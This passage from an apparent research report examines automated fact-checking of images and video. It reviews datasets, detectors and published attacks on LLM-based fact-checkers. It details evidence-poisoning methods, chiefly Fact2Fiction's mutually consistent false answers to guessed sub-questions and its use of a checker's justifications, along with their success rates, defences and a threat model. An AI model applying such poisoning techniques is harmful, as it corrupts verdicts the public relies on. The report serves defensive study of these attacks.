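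Web search adds almost ten points. Removing the initial description lowers the score by 0.21 points, or about one case out of 433. The video still helps, because the system can ask questions about it later, but most of the gain comes from written evidence about the claim. The paper describes no filter to exclude fact-checking sites or pages published later, so some of that evidence may have been another fact-checker's verdict.

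The system still made errors when it misread the video. In one failure that Niu and colleagues examined, it misdescribed details in the footage and rejected an accurate claim. MiniCPM-V is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might do better. But *Perception, Understanding and Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark for checking news videos, reports weak results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on most of its perception and reasoning tasks.

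### A generated video is not the same as a false claim

As with pictures, whether a clip is generated and whether the claim about it is true are separate questions. *VMD-FACT*, presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, includes mismatches in both directions in its dataset, RAVM. One pair labelled real combines a generated video with a true story about a missing cat in Richmond, Virginia, that had ridden off on a delivery truck. Another, labelled fake, combines a video collected online with the claim that McDonald's drink cups all hold the same amount. A perfect detector of generated video would get both pairs wrong if its output were used as the verdict.

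RAVM contains authentic claim-video pairs and pairs in which the researchers altered the claim, the video, the audio or the relation between them. They tried to make the altered pairs consistent, because someone who generates a video to support a false claim will make the two match. For most pairs, comparing the claim with the video therefore reveals little about whether the pair is authentic. Gemini 2.0, an older model by 2026, judged 68.07% of the pairs correctly.

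*VMD-FACT* proposes a checker called IEEG that uses outside evidence. It builds a graph that links what it finds in the video, sound and text to the results of fact-checking, and records which findings depend on which. In the Richmond example, a news report about the cat could support the claim even if the footage showed signs of being generated. IEEG outperformed the general models on RAVM. The graph also lets a reader see whether a "fake" label is based on the pixels or on the fact-checking results.

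Luo and colleagues use a different convention in their dataset, PS-FNVD, which labels videos as real, "cheap fake" (existing footage used misleadingly) or fully synthetic fake. It contains 1,687 real videos, 1,631 cheap fakes and 3,318 generated clips. About half of the generated clips illustrate invented events, and the others accompany true reports, such as a tsunami scene attached to news of a minor earthquake, but all of them count as fake. The cat story would therefore be real in RAVM and fake in PS-FNVD.

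Their system, R-T2V, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model. It receives 16 frames, the post's text and the transcript, but cannot search the web. Before giving a label, it writes an assessment under seven headings. Three concern meaning, such as whether the words match the picture, and four concern physical signs, such as strange lighting or impossible movement. It labelled 84.79% of the test videos correctly, compared with 72.59% for the next-best system.

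Luo and colleagues also hid the frames or the words to see what the system depended on. They report F1, which combines the share of a system's labels that are right (P) with the share of the relevant videos it finds (R) as 2PR/(P + R):

| What R-T2V received | Real news | Cheap fake | Fully synthetic fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Frames only | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
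| Both | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

R-T2V recognises the generated clips almost as well when the words are hidden, so detecting them hardly depends on what the post claims. It is much worse at separating real news from cheap fakes, because both consist of footage from real cameras and the falsehood often lies in the caption or the editing. Adding the words helps somewhat, but a caption and a clip can agree with each other and both be wrong about the date. Catching that kind of error takes outside evidence, which R-T2V doesn't collect.

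The 0.98 may also overstate R-T2V's performance. Every generated clip in the main test lasted five seconds and came from the same generator, Hunyuan Video. Sixteen frames from five seconds are about a third of a second apart, closer together than sixteen frames from a longer news clip, so R-T2V may have recognised some generated clips by this spacing. In a further test on 307 clips from five other generators, it recognised 93.49% overall but only 77.05% of those from OpenAI's Sora 2. *VideoVeritas* (2026) reports that Skyra, another detector based on a vision-language model, also missed many generated videos in a fact-based subset of its test set.

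The comparison with 3MFact depends heavily on which videos the systems have to judge. On PS-FNVD, 3MFact scored 54.62%, barely above the 50% available to a program that always answered "fully synthetic". Luo and colleagues had given it a different search engine, and it had no training on the three labels. On two older datasets of short videos with only real and fake labels, the order reversed:

| Dataset | 3MFact accuracy (%) | R-T2V accuracy (%) |
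|---|---|---|
| FakeSV, Chinese platforms | 81.22 | 75.36 |
| FakeTT, English-language TikTok | 76.61 | 49.05 |

On FakeTT, R-T2V scored below the 58.56% that the same model reached before fine-tuning, so whatever it learned about generated clips did not make it a general checker of video claims.

### Evidence from outside the clip

In 2023, Akhtar and colleagues found that checks of audio and video often retrieved no outside evidence. Most looked for inconsistencies among features of the recording itself, sometimes along with its transcript or metadata (details such as the time of posting).

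Some newer systems use evidence from outside the post. 3MFact searches for written evidence, IEEG includes fact-checking results, and Yu and colleagues' system retrieves other videos to compare with the one being checked. Only the last is designed to find the missing footage itself. Other recent systems still work without search. Fact-R1 (2025) trains a model to reason step by step about a video and its text, and R-T2V (2026) also judges the post from its own contents.

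Researchers have studied sound less than pictures. One reason may be that audio claims were rare in Akhtar and colleagues' sample, although many of the videos they counted separately presumably contained speech. 3MFact and R-T2V use transcripts, and Yu and colleagues' system compares frames. If somebody laid a cloned voice over genuine pictures of the mayor, the transcripts used by 3MFact and R-T2V would include the false announcement but nothing to show that the voice was not the mayor's.

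## Why most attacks on fact-checkers change only text

Some fact-checkers now accept pictures and a few accept video, but almost all published attacks on them still change only text. In the fullest count, a September 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues found 53 attacks: 38 on claims, 13 on evidence and two on claim-evidence pairs. Their table of evidence attacks has 14 rows, so the total may be off by one. They found defences against only 13 of the 53: ten claim attacks, two evidence attacks and one pair attack.

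The 53 attacks are less varied than they might seem, because three papers account for 31 of the 38 claim attacks. Seventeen come from one benchmark, FactEval, which makes small edits such as typos, repeated words and look-alike characters, and two other papers supply seven each. The defences are unevenly spread too, with eight of those in the survey addressing the same pair attack, which uses matched sets to expose models that ignore their evidence.

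Liu and colleagues state in an appendix that the datasets behind these attacks on fact-checkers contain only text, and every attack in their tables changes characters, words or documents. They call for work on "cross-modal adversaries".

Later papers have not changed this pattern much. Leite and colleagues reword claims with persuasion techniques. Ou and colleagues also reword claims, but to attack fact-checkers that search the web, and lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 53.7%. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, plant false sentences in the evidence a checker learns from. At worst, this cut the checker's F1 score by 46.9%, from 0.28 to 0.15, on a dataset with six degrees of truth. None of the three attacks alters images, video or audio. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) does combine false text with altered images, but it tests question answering.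 Work that these papers do not cite may have attacked a complete fact-checker through images, but such experiments are not yet common.

Several explanations are plausible. Some of the facts behind them come from the sources, but the claim that those facts explain why most attacks change only text is mostly inference.

### What the survey leaves out

The pattern comes partly from the survey's scope. Liu and colleagues cover attacks on systems that retrieve evidence and state that they exclude fake-news detection, where multimodal attacks had already appeared. In *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?*, for example, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2022) attacked the words and pictures of social-media posts together. The survey also lists conferences on language processing, machine learning and security as places to search, but none on computer vision or multimedia.

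The survey's scope rule is sensible, but it doesn't fully explain why most of the attacks change only text. Besides image work, the rule excludes text attacks on general text classifiers. It would also have allowed an attack that altered a picture to fool DEFAME, the image-and-text checker described earlier. The survey does include an attack on DEFAME, but that attack uses only text.

### What the benchmarks contain

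In the survey's tables, 37 of the 38 claim attacks and 13 of the 14 listed evidence attacks use FEVER. This dataset consists of written claims and Wikipedia text, so it has no images to alter.

The datasets contain only text, and we can fairly safely infer that this has kept researchers working on text. A new attack has to be compared with older ones, which is easiest on the data the older ones used. For example, Leite and colleagues ran six earlier types of attack alongside their own on FEVER and FEVEROUS, a related dataset with longer claims and evidence that includes Wikipedia tables and lists.

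AVeriTeC is closer to real fact-checking, with 4,568 claims that 50 organisations had checked and evidence from the web, but the one surveyed attack that uses it still changes only text. Its image-and-text counterpart, AVerImaTeC, appeared only in 2025, the same year as the survey. If the lack of suitable data was the main obstacle, image attacks should become more common as researchers adopt the newer datasets. All the 2026 attacks described above were limited to written claims, but a year is a short time for researchers to change their methods.

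### What image and video experiments cost

Experiments with live image search or video are probably harder to repeat than experiments with text. This may be a reason for avoiding pictures, but that is an inference, because none of these papers says so. Leite and colleagues come closest. They say they used only small open models because companies often withdraw closed models or update them without notice, and because larger open models are too expensive for most research groups.

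Live image search probably has the same problem in a worse form. A search engine's index changes constantly, so a second team might get different results a month later. A researcher who planted a picture on the open web would also have to wait for the search engine to find it and accept that the public might see it.

A stored collection avoids most of this. AVeriTeC supplies one for each claim, and the AVerImaTeC shared task supplied stored image-search results. Computing time remains a problem. Leite and colleagues reworded 6,666 FEVER test claims with 15 techniques each, producing about 100,000 claims. The second-placed system in the AVerImaTeC task took almost six minutes per claim. At that speed, checking all 100,000 one after another would take over 400 days.

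But an experiment doesn't need 100,000 attempts. The attack on DEFAME used 269 claims. Cost can explain why experiments on image-and-text checkers would be small, but it is a less convincing reason why there are so few.

Video is a harder case because the files are larger and researchers agree less on how to test robustness. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* describes evaluation methods as fragmented, particularly outside settings that combine images and text.

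### Whether the right answer stays the same

For text, researchers have workable ways to check that an attack leaves the correct verdict unchanged. Leite and colleagues began with 23 persuasion techniques and had annotators judge 30 claims reworded with each one. They dropped the eight techniques that kept the original label in no more than 80% of cases. With the remaining 15, under 1.5% of the claims switched between true and false. Ou and colleagues use software to compare the meanings of the original and altered text, and people check the borderline cases.

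It is less obvious what counts as the same claim when the picture changes. Take the post that presents a photograph of the Westbridge flood as Norford:

- If the attacker substitutes a genuine photograph of last week's flood in Norford, the post becomes true.
- If they substitute a flood in a third city, the post is still false, but the evidence about Westbridge no longer shows why.
- If they crop out a shop sign that names Westbridge, the post is false for the same reason as before.
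- If they change the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, the post still makes the same false claim. Strictly speaking, though, the picture is now a manipulated one, and a dataset with a separate label for manipulation would need a rule for this.

The difficulty is therefore real for visible substitutions but fairly minor for crops and invisible changes. Leite's and Ou's teams show that text researchers are careful about labels, but not that concern about labels has deterred anyone from working with images.

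The explanation also doesn't apply to attacks on evidence. Planting a false picture as evidence leaves the claim unchanged, so the claim's truth value cannot change. Labels therefore can't explain why the evidence attacks in the survey use only text too.

### Whether text is enough

Researchers may have had little reason to try pictures because text attacks already work well. Liu and colleagues describe an attack that rewrites FEVER claims in conversational language, which reduced the share of relevant documents that one search component found from 90% to 72.2%. In Leite and colleagues' experiment, the classifiers received the correct evidence, but their accuracy still fell to between 12.7% and 16.4% when the attacker could choose the most damaging rewording of each FEVER claim.

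Text can also override what a model sees. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used 920 multiple-choice questions about pictures that 11 vision-language models had all answered correctly. The researchers gave each model a written argument for a wrong answer, and average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. GPT-4o-mini dropped to 16.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the misleading arguments, stayed at 84.6%. The task was question answering, and the false text came from the user rather than from retrieved evidence, so the numbers don't carry over to fact-checkers. But they suggest an attacker may be able to change a model's answer about a picture without altering the picture.

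However, pictures do influence verdicts. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) notes that earlier studies commonly found that visual evidence can improve fact-checking accuracy. If so, false pictures can presumably reduce it.

The most direct evidence would come from a text-only attack on a checker that accepts pictures. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to this, although the claims being checked had no pictures either.

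### Fact2Fiction

He et al. tested Fact2Fiction, an evidence-poisoning attack, on DEFAME, Simple and InFact, which won a 2024 competition on AVeriTeC. DEFAME and InFact divide a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each, while Simple searches for the claim as written. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, which the attack also used to write its false evidence.

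The attacker in this experiment cannot see how the fact-checker works internally, but can submit a claim, read the verdict and justification, and add text to the collection that the system searches. He et al. consider this realistic because AVeriTeC's evidence comes from nearly 400,000 web sources, including sites where anyone can post. However, they put the false text directly into the stored collection, whereas an attacker on the open web would first have to get it published and indexed.

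Each claim had an average of 823 genuine items of evidence. Planting 1% of that number means adding about eight items, and 8% means about 66. The attacker tried to turn "supported" into "refuted" or the reverse on claims that the system had judged correctly. The comparison is with PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on systems that answer from retrieved text. These are the attack success rates:

| System | PoisonedRAG, 1% planted | Fact2Fiction, 1% planted | PoisonedRAG, 8% planted | Fact2Fiction, 8% planted |
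|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME (269 claims) | 33.5 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 63.6 |
| InFact (274 claims) | 35.8 | 46.0 | 45.3 | 59.9 |
| Simple (265 claims) | 42.4 | 43.4 | 57.4 | 65.7 |

With about eight planted items per claim, Fact2Fiction reversed DEFAME's verdict on 114 of the 269 claims (42.4%). The figure rises to 55.8% if every wrong verdict counts, including "not enough evidence". Some of these verdicts could have changed without the attack, because a language model may give different answers on different runs. Fact2Fiction's margin over PoisonedRAG is also uncertain. PoisonedRAG's figure on DEFAME at the 1% level is 33.5% in the paper's main results but 25.2% in an appendix, for what appears to be the same test.

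#### How sub-questions blunt older attacks

PoisonedRAG writes false evidence about the claim as a whole and makes it resemble the claim, so that a search for the claim will find it. The attack works less well when the system searches for something other than the claim.

He and colleagues give the example of the claim that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. PoisonedRAG might plant a statement that Connery's friends confirm he wrote to Steve Jobs. But a checker that divides the claim into sub-questions may search for the source that first published the letter. The planted statement is unlikely to appear in the results, and doesn't identify the source if it does. Genuine pages show that the story came from Scoopertino, a satirical website about Apple. Even if the planted statement misleads the checker on another sub-question, finding the source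 can still lead it to the right verdict.

The results broadly support this account. At the 8% level, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 57.4% of claims against Simple but only 42.4% against DEFAME and 45.3% against InFact. DEFAME and InFact seem to resist the attack in different ways. Planted text made up 88.1% of the evidence Simple retrieved, 83.9% of DEFAME's and 63.2% of InFact's. DEFAME retrieved almost as much planted text as Simple but was misled less often, while InFact also retrieved less of it.

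Fact2Fiction gets around the defence by guessing the sub-questions and planting false answers that agree with one another. The guesses don't have to match the system's own questions exactly, since the attack also worked on DEFAME, which has no fixed list of questions. The false text doesn't have to outnumber the genuine text either. At the 1% level, the attack succeeded on 46.0% of claims even though false text made up only about a quarter of what InFact retrieved.

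#### What a justification gives away

A fact-checker publishes its reasons so that readers can judge them, but attackers can read them too. In an example from He and colleagues' paper, the system refutes the claim that New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening, and explains that the bill protects people's right to grow food for their own use. An attacker who reads this explanation knows which point the verdict depends on and can plant text that disputes it. The justification also shows which sub-questions mattered most, so the attacker can concentrate on those.

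He and colleagues removed each of these uses in turn. At the 1% level, when the attack no longer tailored its false answers to the justification, success on DEFAME fell only from 42.4% to 40.9%. When it spread the planted text evenly across the sub-questions, success fell to 34.6%. On InFact, the same change reduced success from 46.0% to 33.6%, below PoisonedRAG's 35.8%. So with few planted items, most of Fact2Fiction's advantage came from knowing which sub-questions mattered to the verdict. The effect was smaller with more planted text, since the attacker could then cover every sub-question.

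Designers of fact-checkers could reveal less to attackers by making justifications vaguer, but vaguer justifications would be less useful to readers, and an unexplained verdict is hard to trust.

#### What the defences achieved

He and colleagues tested how two defences affected attack success at the 1% level. The first has the system check a paraphrase of the claim instead of the wording the attacker prepared for. The second discards retrieved texts that are unusually similar to one another, on the theory that one attacker wrote them.

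| System and attack | No defence (%) | Paraphrased claim (%) | Similarity filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, PoisonedRAG | 33.5 | 34.2 | 10.0 |
| DEFAME, Fact2Fiction | 42.4 | 39.4 | 26.0 |
| InFact, PoisonedRAG | 35.8 | 35.4 | 13.9 |
| InFact, Fact2Fiction | 46.0 | 39.4 | 26.6 |

Paraphrasing helped little. The similarity filter worked better against PoisonedRAG than against Fact2Fiction, probably because Fact2Fiction's answers to different sub-questions are less alike. Using a language model to score how unnatural the text was did not separate planted evidence from genuine evidence, because their scores overlapped too much.

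The similarity filter reduced Fact2Fiction's success by about two-fifths, so He and colleagues' conclusion that current defences are ineffective seems too strong in its case. The filter is still far from adequate, because both systems gave some kind of wrong verdict on about 47% of the claims with it on. When PoisonedRAG attacked DEFAME, the filter cut reversed verdicts to 10.0%, but 35.3% of all verdicts were still wrong. One possible reason is that the filter discards useful evidence along with the false.

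#### How far the result depends on the model

The 42.4% figure belongs to DEFAME running on GPT-4o-mini. When He and colleagues ran DEFAME on two other models, the attack did much less well at the 1% level:

| Model running DEFAME | Fact2Fiction, 1% planted | Fact2Fiction, 8% planted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.4 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.5 | 46.6 |

It still beat PoisonedRAG on both, but by only three or four percentage points at the 1% level. A better model also helps the attacker. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the false evidence and DEFAME stayed on GPT-4o-mini, the attack's success rate rose to 50.9% at the 1% level and 70.6% at the 8% level. All of these models are old by 2026, and the results don't show whether newer ones would help the attacker or the fact-checker more.

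### What success through text leaves open

Fact2Fiction is reasonable evidence that text alone can be enough. Using only text, an attacker with access to the evidence collection defeated a fact-checker that also accepts images. That would be a good reason for an attacker, or a researcher with a limited budget, to start with text.

Most attacks change only text, but that is not evidence that the image channel is safe. An attacker who can use either text or pictures can reverse at least as many claims as one who can use only text. He and colleagues measured which claims an attacker can reverse with text under particular conditions. Their experiment puts no limit on which claims an attacker can reverse with pictures. There could be none, or they could include claims that resist every text attack.

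There is some reason to expect such claims among those with pictures. In the Norford example, a reverse image search would not normally return planted text that appears without the photograph, so the 2019 Westbridge report would still contradict the caption. DEFAME's results on VERITE suggest that it relies heavily on reverse image search for image-and-text claims. An attacker who wanted DEFAME to accept the Norford post would therefore have good reason to interfere with the photograph or the image search. AVeriTeC cannot test either attack because its claims are written.

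## What makes an attack cross-modal, and who would mount one

Someone who wants a fact-checker to approve the Norford post could alter the photograph, the caption or the pages a search will find. Some of these changes would fool the checker, but others would change the post so much that the right answer changes too. We therefore need a precise rule for when an attack has succeeded.

### When an attack succeeds

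Write a post as a pair (t, v), where t is its text and v its picture or video. Let E be all the material that the system can search for evidence. The fact-checker f takes all three and returns a verdict, f(t, v, E). Let g(t, v) be the verdict that is true of the post. An attack starts from a post that the system judges correctly:

f(t, v, E) = g(t, v).

The attacker then changes one or more of the three, which gives t′, v′ and E′ (anything the attacker leaves alone stays as it was). The attack succeeds if

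f(t′, v′, E′) ≠ g(t′, v′).

The right-hand side is the true verdict on the changed post, not the original. If the attacker wants a particular wrong verdict, the system must also return that verdict.

Research on general-purpose models often uses a different test. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, count an attack as successful if the model's new output differs from its old output, with a limit on how far the input may move. For invisible changes to a picture the two tests agree, provided the first output was right, because the picture still shows what it showed before. They can disagree when the change is visible:

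- The system correctly refutes the Norford post. Somebody replaces the Westbridge photograph with a genuine one of last week's flood in Norford, and the system now returns "supported". The output has changed, so the old-output test records a successful attack, but the system was right both times.
- The system correctly supports a post with the genuine Norford photograph. Somebody replaces it with the Westbridge one, and the system still returns "supported". The output is the same, so the old-output test records no attack, but the system has just approved a false post.

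Limiting the size of the change doesn't solve this for text, as the one-digit correction to the Harvard claim showed. Liu and colleagues require an effective attack on a text fact-checker to leave the correct label unchanged, so that the result can be scored against the original label. This rule is simpler and works well for rewording, but it excludes both of the swaps above, and the second is a failure that anyone running a fact-checker would want to know about. If an experiment allows such swaps, someone has to determine the correct verdict again after each one.

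E does not appear in g, because what happened in Norford doesn't depend on what anyone publishes about it. If "supported" only meant agreement with the retrieved evidence, as it does for most systems, a checker that accepted a planted article would be correct, and evidence poisoning could never succeed. The success condition therefore has to compare the verdict with the facts.

The label "not enough information" is awkward here because it describes the evidence, not whether the claim is true. One workable convention is to let g be the verdict that the genuine evidence supports. If an attacker hides the 2019 Westbridge page and the system returns "not enough information", the verdict counts as wrong, even though it is arguably reasonable given what the system could find.

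The correct verdict is sometimes disputed. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *MMMMM*, studied misleading image posts from X in seven languages and found that pictures giving a slanted version of the truth were among the most common types. For example, a photograph of the only flooded street in Norford might carry the caption "Norford under water". People could reasonably disagree about the verdict before any attack, so an experiment on posts like this would partly measure their disagreement.

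### Four kinds of attack

Four terms need to stay separate:

- A text-only attack on a multimodal system changes words and nothing else, although the system also accepts pictures. Fact2Fiction's attack on DEFAME is an example.
- An image-only attack changes a picture and leaves all the separate text alone.
- A joint attack changes two or more modalities together.
- A cross-modal attack works through the way the system relates one modality to another.

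The terms "text-only", "image-only" and "joint" describe what the attacker changes, while "cross-modal" describes why the system fails, so an attack can be both image-only and cross-modal.

A joint attack need not be cross-modal. Suppose an attacker misspells a caption to disrupt the web search, and also alters an AI-generated picture so that a detector classifies it as real. Each change defeats a separate component. As a rough test, an attack isn't cross-modal if it would work equally well on a system that judged the words and the picture separately and never compared them.

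Published definitions of a cross-modal attack conflict. Jiang and colleagues describe cross-modal attacks as "jointly perturbing both visual and textual inputs", which this report calls a joint attack. Later in the same survey, they use the name for attacks that exploit poor alignment between modalities, such as giving a model a picture and a text that contradict each other. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, say that the attacker manipulates one modality to influence how the model processes another. Writing a false place name into a photograph would be a cross-modal attack under Kapoor and colleagues' definition but not under Jiang and colleagues' first one, because the accompanying text stays the same.

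Kapoor and colleagues' definition is closer to the one used here, but taken literally it covers too much. It includes altered recordings that make speech-recognition software transcribe the wrong words, on the grounds that the output is text. A vision-language model also answers in text, so by the same reasoning almost every image attack on one would be cross-modal, and calling an attack "image-only" would add no information. It is more useful to look at how the system relates the modalities in the post and the evidence, whatever the form of its output.

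### Four changes to the flood photograph

In each of these variants of the original Norford post, the true verdict should remain "refuted":

| Change | What the attacker alters | Cross-modal? |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the caption | Text | Usually not |
| Alter the photograph so that a search misses the original | Image | Arguable |
| Write "Norford" on a shop sign in the photograph | Image | Yes |
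| Plant an article that repeats the photograph and caption | Text and image in the evidence | Yes |

The reworded caption must still make the false claim. If it becomes "Could Norford look like this by spring?", the post no longer includes the claim that the photograph shows Norford, so a checker that doesn't refute it hasn't failed. A rewording can be cross-modal even though it changes only text. "People wade past shops in Norford" describes what is visible, so it may be closer to the photograph in a shared embedding space such as CLIP's. If the system accepts the caption because of that closeness, the attacker has exploited the comparison between text and picture.

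The altered photograph is the hardest to classify. Reverse image search compares pictures with pictures, so the step that fails involves only one modality. However, the system runs the search to find a written date and place to compare with the caption, and the attacker wants to prevent that comparison. One could defend calling the attack either single-modal or cross-modal. An experimenter can avoid most of the argument by reporting which component failed.

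The shop sign is a clearer example. A program that only looked for traces of editing might well detect the edit, whichever city the sign named. The false name helps the attacker only if the system reads the sign and treats it as confirmation of the caption.

The planted article is both joint and cross-modal. It may contain an unaltered photograph and a true statement that Norford flooded, but pairing them is false. The attack works if the system accepts the pairing because it also appears elsewhere. The 2019 page is still online, so the system may find both that page and the planted article and have to choose between them.

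### Is a miscaptioned photograph already an attack?

The original Norford post, with nothing added, is arguably not an attack on the fact-checker. The person who posted the Westbridge photograph probably just wanted to mislead other people, and the checker is meant to catch such posts. If every false post counted as an attack, the attack success rate would be little more than the ordinary error rate on false posts.

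But the formal condition does not require intent. If we treat the genuine Norford photograph as the original input and the Westbridge one as the altered input, a checker that approves the result has failed in the way the condition describes. The poster has also chosen a picture that fits the words, which misleads a system that relies on similarity. A reader who sees a false post marked "supported" is equally misinformed whatever the poster intended.

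Posting a miscaptioned photograph counts as an attack only if the poster was adapting to the checker. Someone who tries ten flood photographs on a public fact-checker and posts the one it approves has attacked it, even without altering the image. If someone who had never heard of the checker posted the same photograph, that would be ordinary misinformation, but nobody could tell the two cases apart from the posts alone. For experiments, it makes sense to report the error rate on ordinary miscaptioned photographs as a baseline, and to count failures as attacks only when someone has adapted to the system.

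### Who can reach which part of the system

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. Liu and colleagues sort text attacks by whether they target evidence retrieval or the verdict. The following table extends this classification to all four stages of fact-checking and to other modalities. Its entries on who can reach each part are inferred from how the systems described earlier work.

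| Stage | Text | Picture | Video and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim detection | The caption's wording: anyone who posts | Words and places shown in the picture: anyone who posts | Speech, on-screen text and the order of shots: anyone who posts |
| Evidence retrieval | Pages that the search can find: anyone who can publish there, or for a closed collection its maintainers or an intruder | Copies with a false date or place: anyone who can publish where the search looks. The match with earlier copies: anyone who posts | Copies with false titles or dates: anyone with an account on the video site |
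| Verdict | Persuasive wording in the post or the evidence: whoever wrote it | Small pixel changes fitted to the model: someone with technical skill, plus a similar model or many attempts | Similar changes across many frames or in the sound: someone with technical skill and more computing time |
| Justification | Anyone may read it, but only the operator can change it directly | Pictures cited as evidence: whoever supplied them | Clips cited as evidence: whoever supplied them |

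An ordinary user controls the whole post and can also publish evidence on the open web. They can read the fact-checker's justifications too, which He and colleagues showed to be useful for choosing what evidence to plant.

An attacker needs to know more about a model to fit pixel changes to it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that usually only a developer's staff know a system in full, unless the model is openly released. But an attacker may not need the exact model. Jiang and colleagues' survey describes attacks that researchers prepared on open models such as CLIP and then used successfully on other vision-language models. These attacks are less certain to work on a fact-checker. In one study in the survey, small changes to pictures badly disrupted classification and captioning but only slightly reduced accuracy in answering questions about the pictures, a task closer to fact-checking.

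The table leaves out attacks on training data. Kapoor and colleagues describe backdoor attacks, in which someone adds altered examples to the training data so that a hidden trigger later changes the model's answers. They consider these attacks easy because so much data and so many models are openly available. A backdoor attack on a particular fact-checker might fail, though, because the attacker would have to guess which data its developers, or the makers of its underlying model, would use.

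### Operation Overload

A pro-Russian campaign has been deliberately targeting fact-checkers since at least August 2023. For *Operation Overload*, an investigation by the Finnish organisation CheckFirst and its partner Reset Tech, Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024) collected 221 emails that the campaign had sent to 20 organisations. The senders posed as concerned citizens and asked journalists to check stories that the campaign had invented. Accounts on X did the same in public replies, contacting over 800 organisations in more than 75 countries. One account posted 128 of these replies within a few hours.

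The fabrications combined several modalities but used fairly ordinary methods. More than 85% of the 150 or so videos the investigators collected carried the stolen logo of a Western news outlet. The footage was old material from YouTube. For example, a fake Euronews report about a Ukrainian beautician showed the arrest of a Polish woman in Gdansk, and a reverse image search led to the local police's original video from 2021. The operators also circulated photographs of political graffiti. A forensics specialist examined 53 of them and found signs of forgery in 42, though the signs were weak in ten cases. He thought a designer had probably drawn the graffiti and added it to real street photographs with standard editing software.

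Atanasova and colleagues call the tactic most relevant to cross-modal attacks "content amalgamation". In one post, a doctored graffiti photograph appeared beside a fabricated screenshot of the newspaper *Le Parisien* reporting on the graffiti, so the fake report appeared to confirm the fake photograph. The operators spread each story first on Telegram, then on Kremlin-aligned websites, then on X and by email, so anyone who searched for it could find it in several places. A checker that counted supporting pages would be vulnerable to this, while one that looked for the report on *Le Parisien*'s own website might not be.

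However, the emails went to people, and Atanasova and colleagues do not describe any attempt to fool an automated system. The operators' goals also differ from the success condition given above, because they could benefit even if every verdict was correct. According to the investigators, the operators wanted to use up fact-checkers' time and to gain publicity even from articles that debunked their stories. When a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one sender with an assessment of the stories, the sender asked whether as many people as possible could see the work.

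Wasting an automated checker's time would take far more material than wasting a newsroom's. CheckFirst's third *Operation Overload* report counts over 700 emails and nearly 600 falsified items since September 2024. Even the slow second-placed system from the AVerImaTeC shared task could check all of those items, one after another, in under 60 hours. That many investigations would be a serious burden for a newsroom.

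It isn't clear how well Operation Overload works now. Fact-checkers in Southeast Europe report in SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* that it affects them much less than it did, thanks to greater awareness and better security. But HSToday's *Report Highlights AI-Driven Russian Bot Network Using Scandals for Influence Operations* describes a February 2026 campaign by the same network, also called "Matryoshka", that used AI-generated media and large numbers of fake accounts.

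### Simple deception and technical perturbation

AMMeBa, the study of fact-checked media introduced earlier, also suggests that real misinformation tends to use simple methods. Dufour and colleagues found that most image manipulations required no technical sophistication. Text was very common in the pictures and often stated the false claim. The altered shop sign in the Norford example is therefore close to what people already do. A fact-checker can't avoid such attacks by ignoring text in pictures, because it would then miss many ordinary claims.

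AMMeBa's data stop in 2023, and Borenstein and colleagues report that about 40% of the images annotated with its categories did not fit them. Their newer data come from Community Notes on X. They found AI-generated content especially often in posts about technology and science, while false posts about vaccination used pictures from news outlets unusually often, apparently to seem more credible. Overload probably stole logos for the same reason.

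Influence campaigns now use AI widely, but mainly to produce more material. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report from the analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed Overload and several other campaigns and found that AI had made production faster and cheaper, but quality stayed low and few real users engaged with the results. Atanasova and colleagues were more impressed by the skill of the graffiti fakes, but those were probably handmade. Not every campaign uses AI. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations With AI, New Report Shows* cites figures from the European Union's diplomatic service, which recorded 540 cases of foreign manipulation in 2025 and found AI-generated text, synthetic audio or manipulated video in 27% of the incidents it analysed.

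The methods these investigations describe are false captions, borrowed logos, edited photographs and generated clips. Pixel changes computed to fool a model are not among them. This is only weak evidence that nobody uses such changes, because fact-checkers mostly record what they can see, and these changes are designed to be invisible. Atanasova and colleagues also warn that compression on social media can erase the traces that forensic tools look for. (It might damage the attacker's changes as well.)

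A better reason to think technical attacks are rare is that they would not have helped these campaigns much. The campaigns were aimed at people, and a change that only a machine can detect does not persuade a human reader. Such attacks could become more useful if platforms use automated checkers to decide more of what people see. Liu and colleagues expect platforms to rely more on these checkers, citing Meta's decision to replace its partnerships with professional fact-checkers with notes written by users.

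People can also ask a general-purpose chatbot whether a picture or video is genuine. The closest recent evidence is Yu and colleagues' test on doctored videos, though it used a research set-up rather than ordinary users' questions. GPT-5.5 did far better with real footage in a false context than with replaced faces. This suggests that a deceiver who expects the audience to consult such a model has more to gain from altering the footage than from simply adding a false caption.

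Planting false evidence might be easier still, because the attacker would not need to know anything about the model that gives the verdict. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, many of them imitating news outlets or political organisations. It has also posed as made-up fact-checking organisations in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Its operators seem to have been targeting readers, but they could use the same sites to publish a real photograph with a false caption where a fact-checker might retrieve it.

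## Attacks that alter the post being checked

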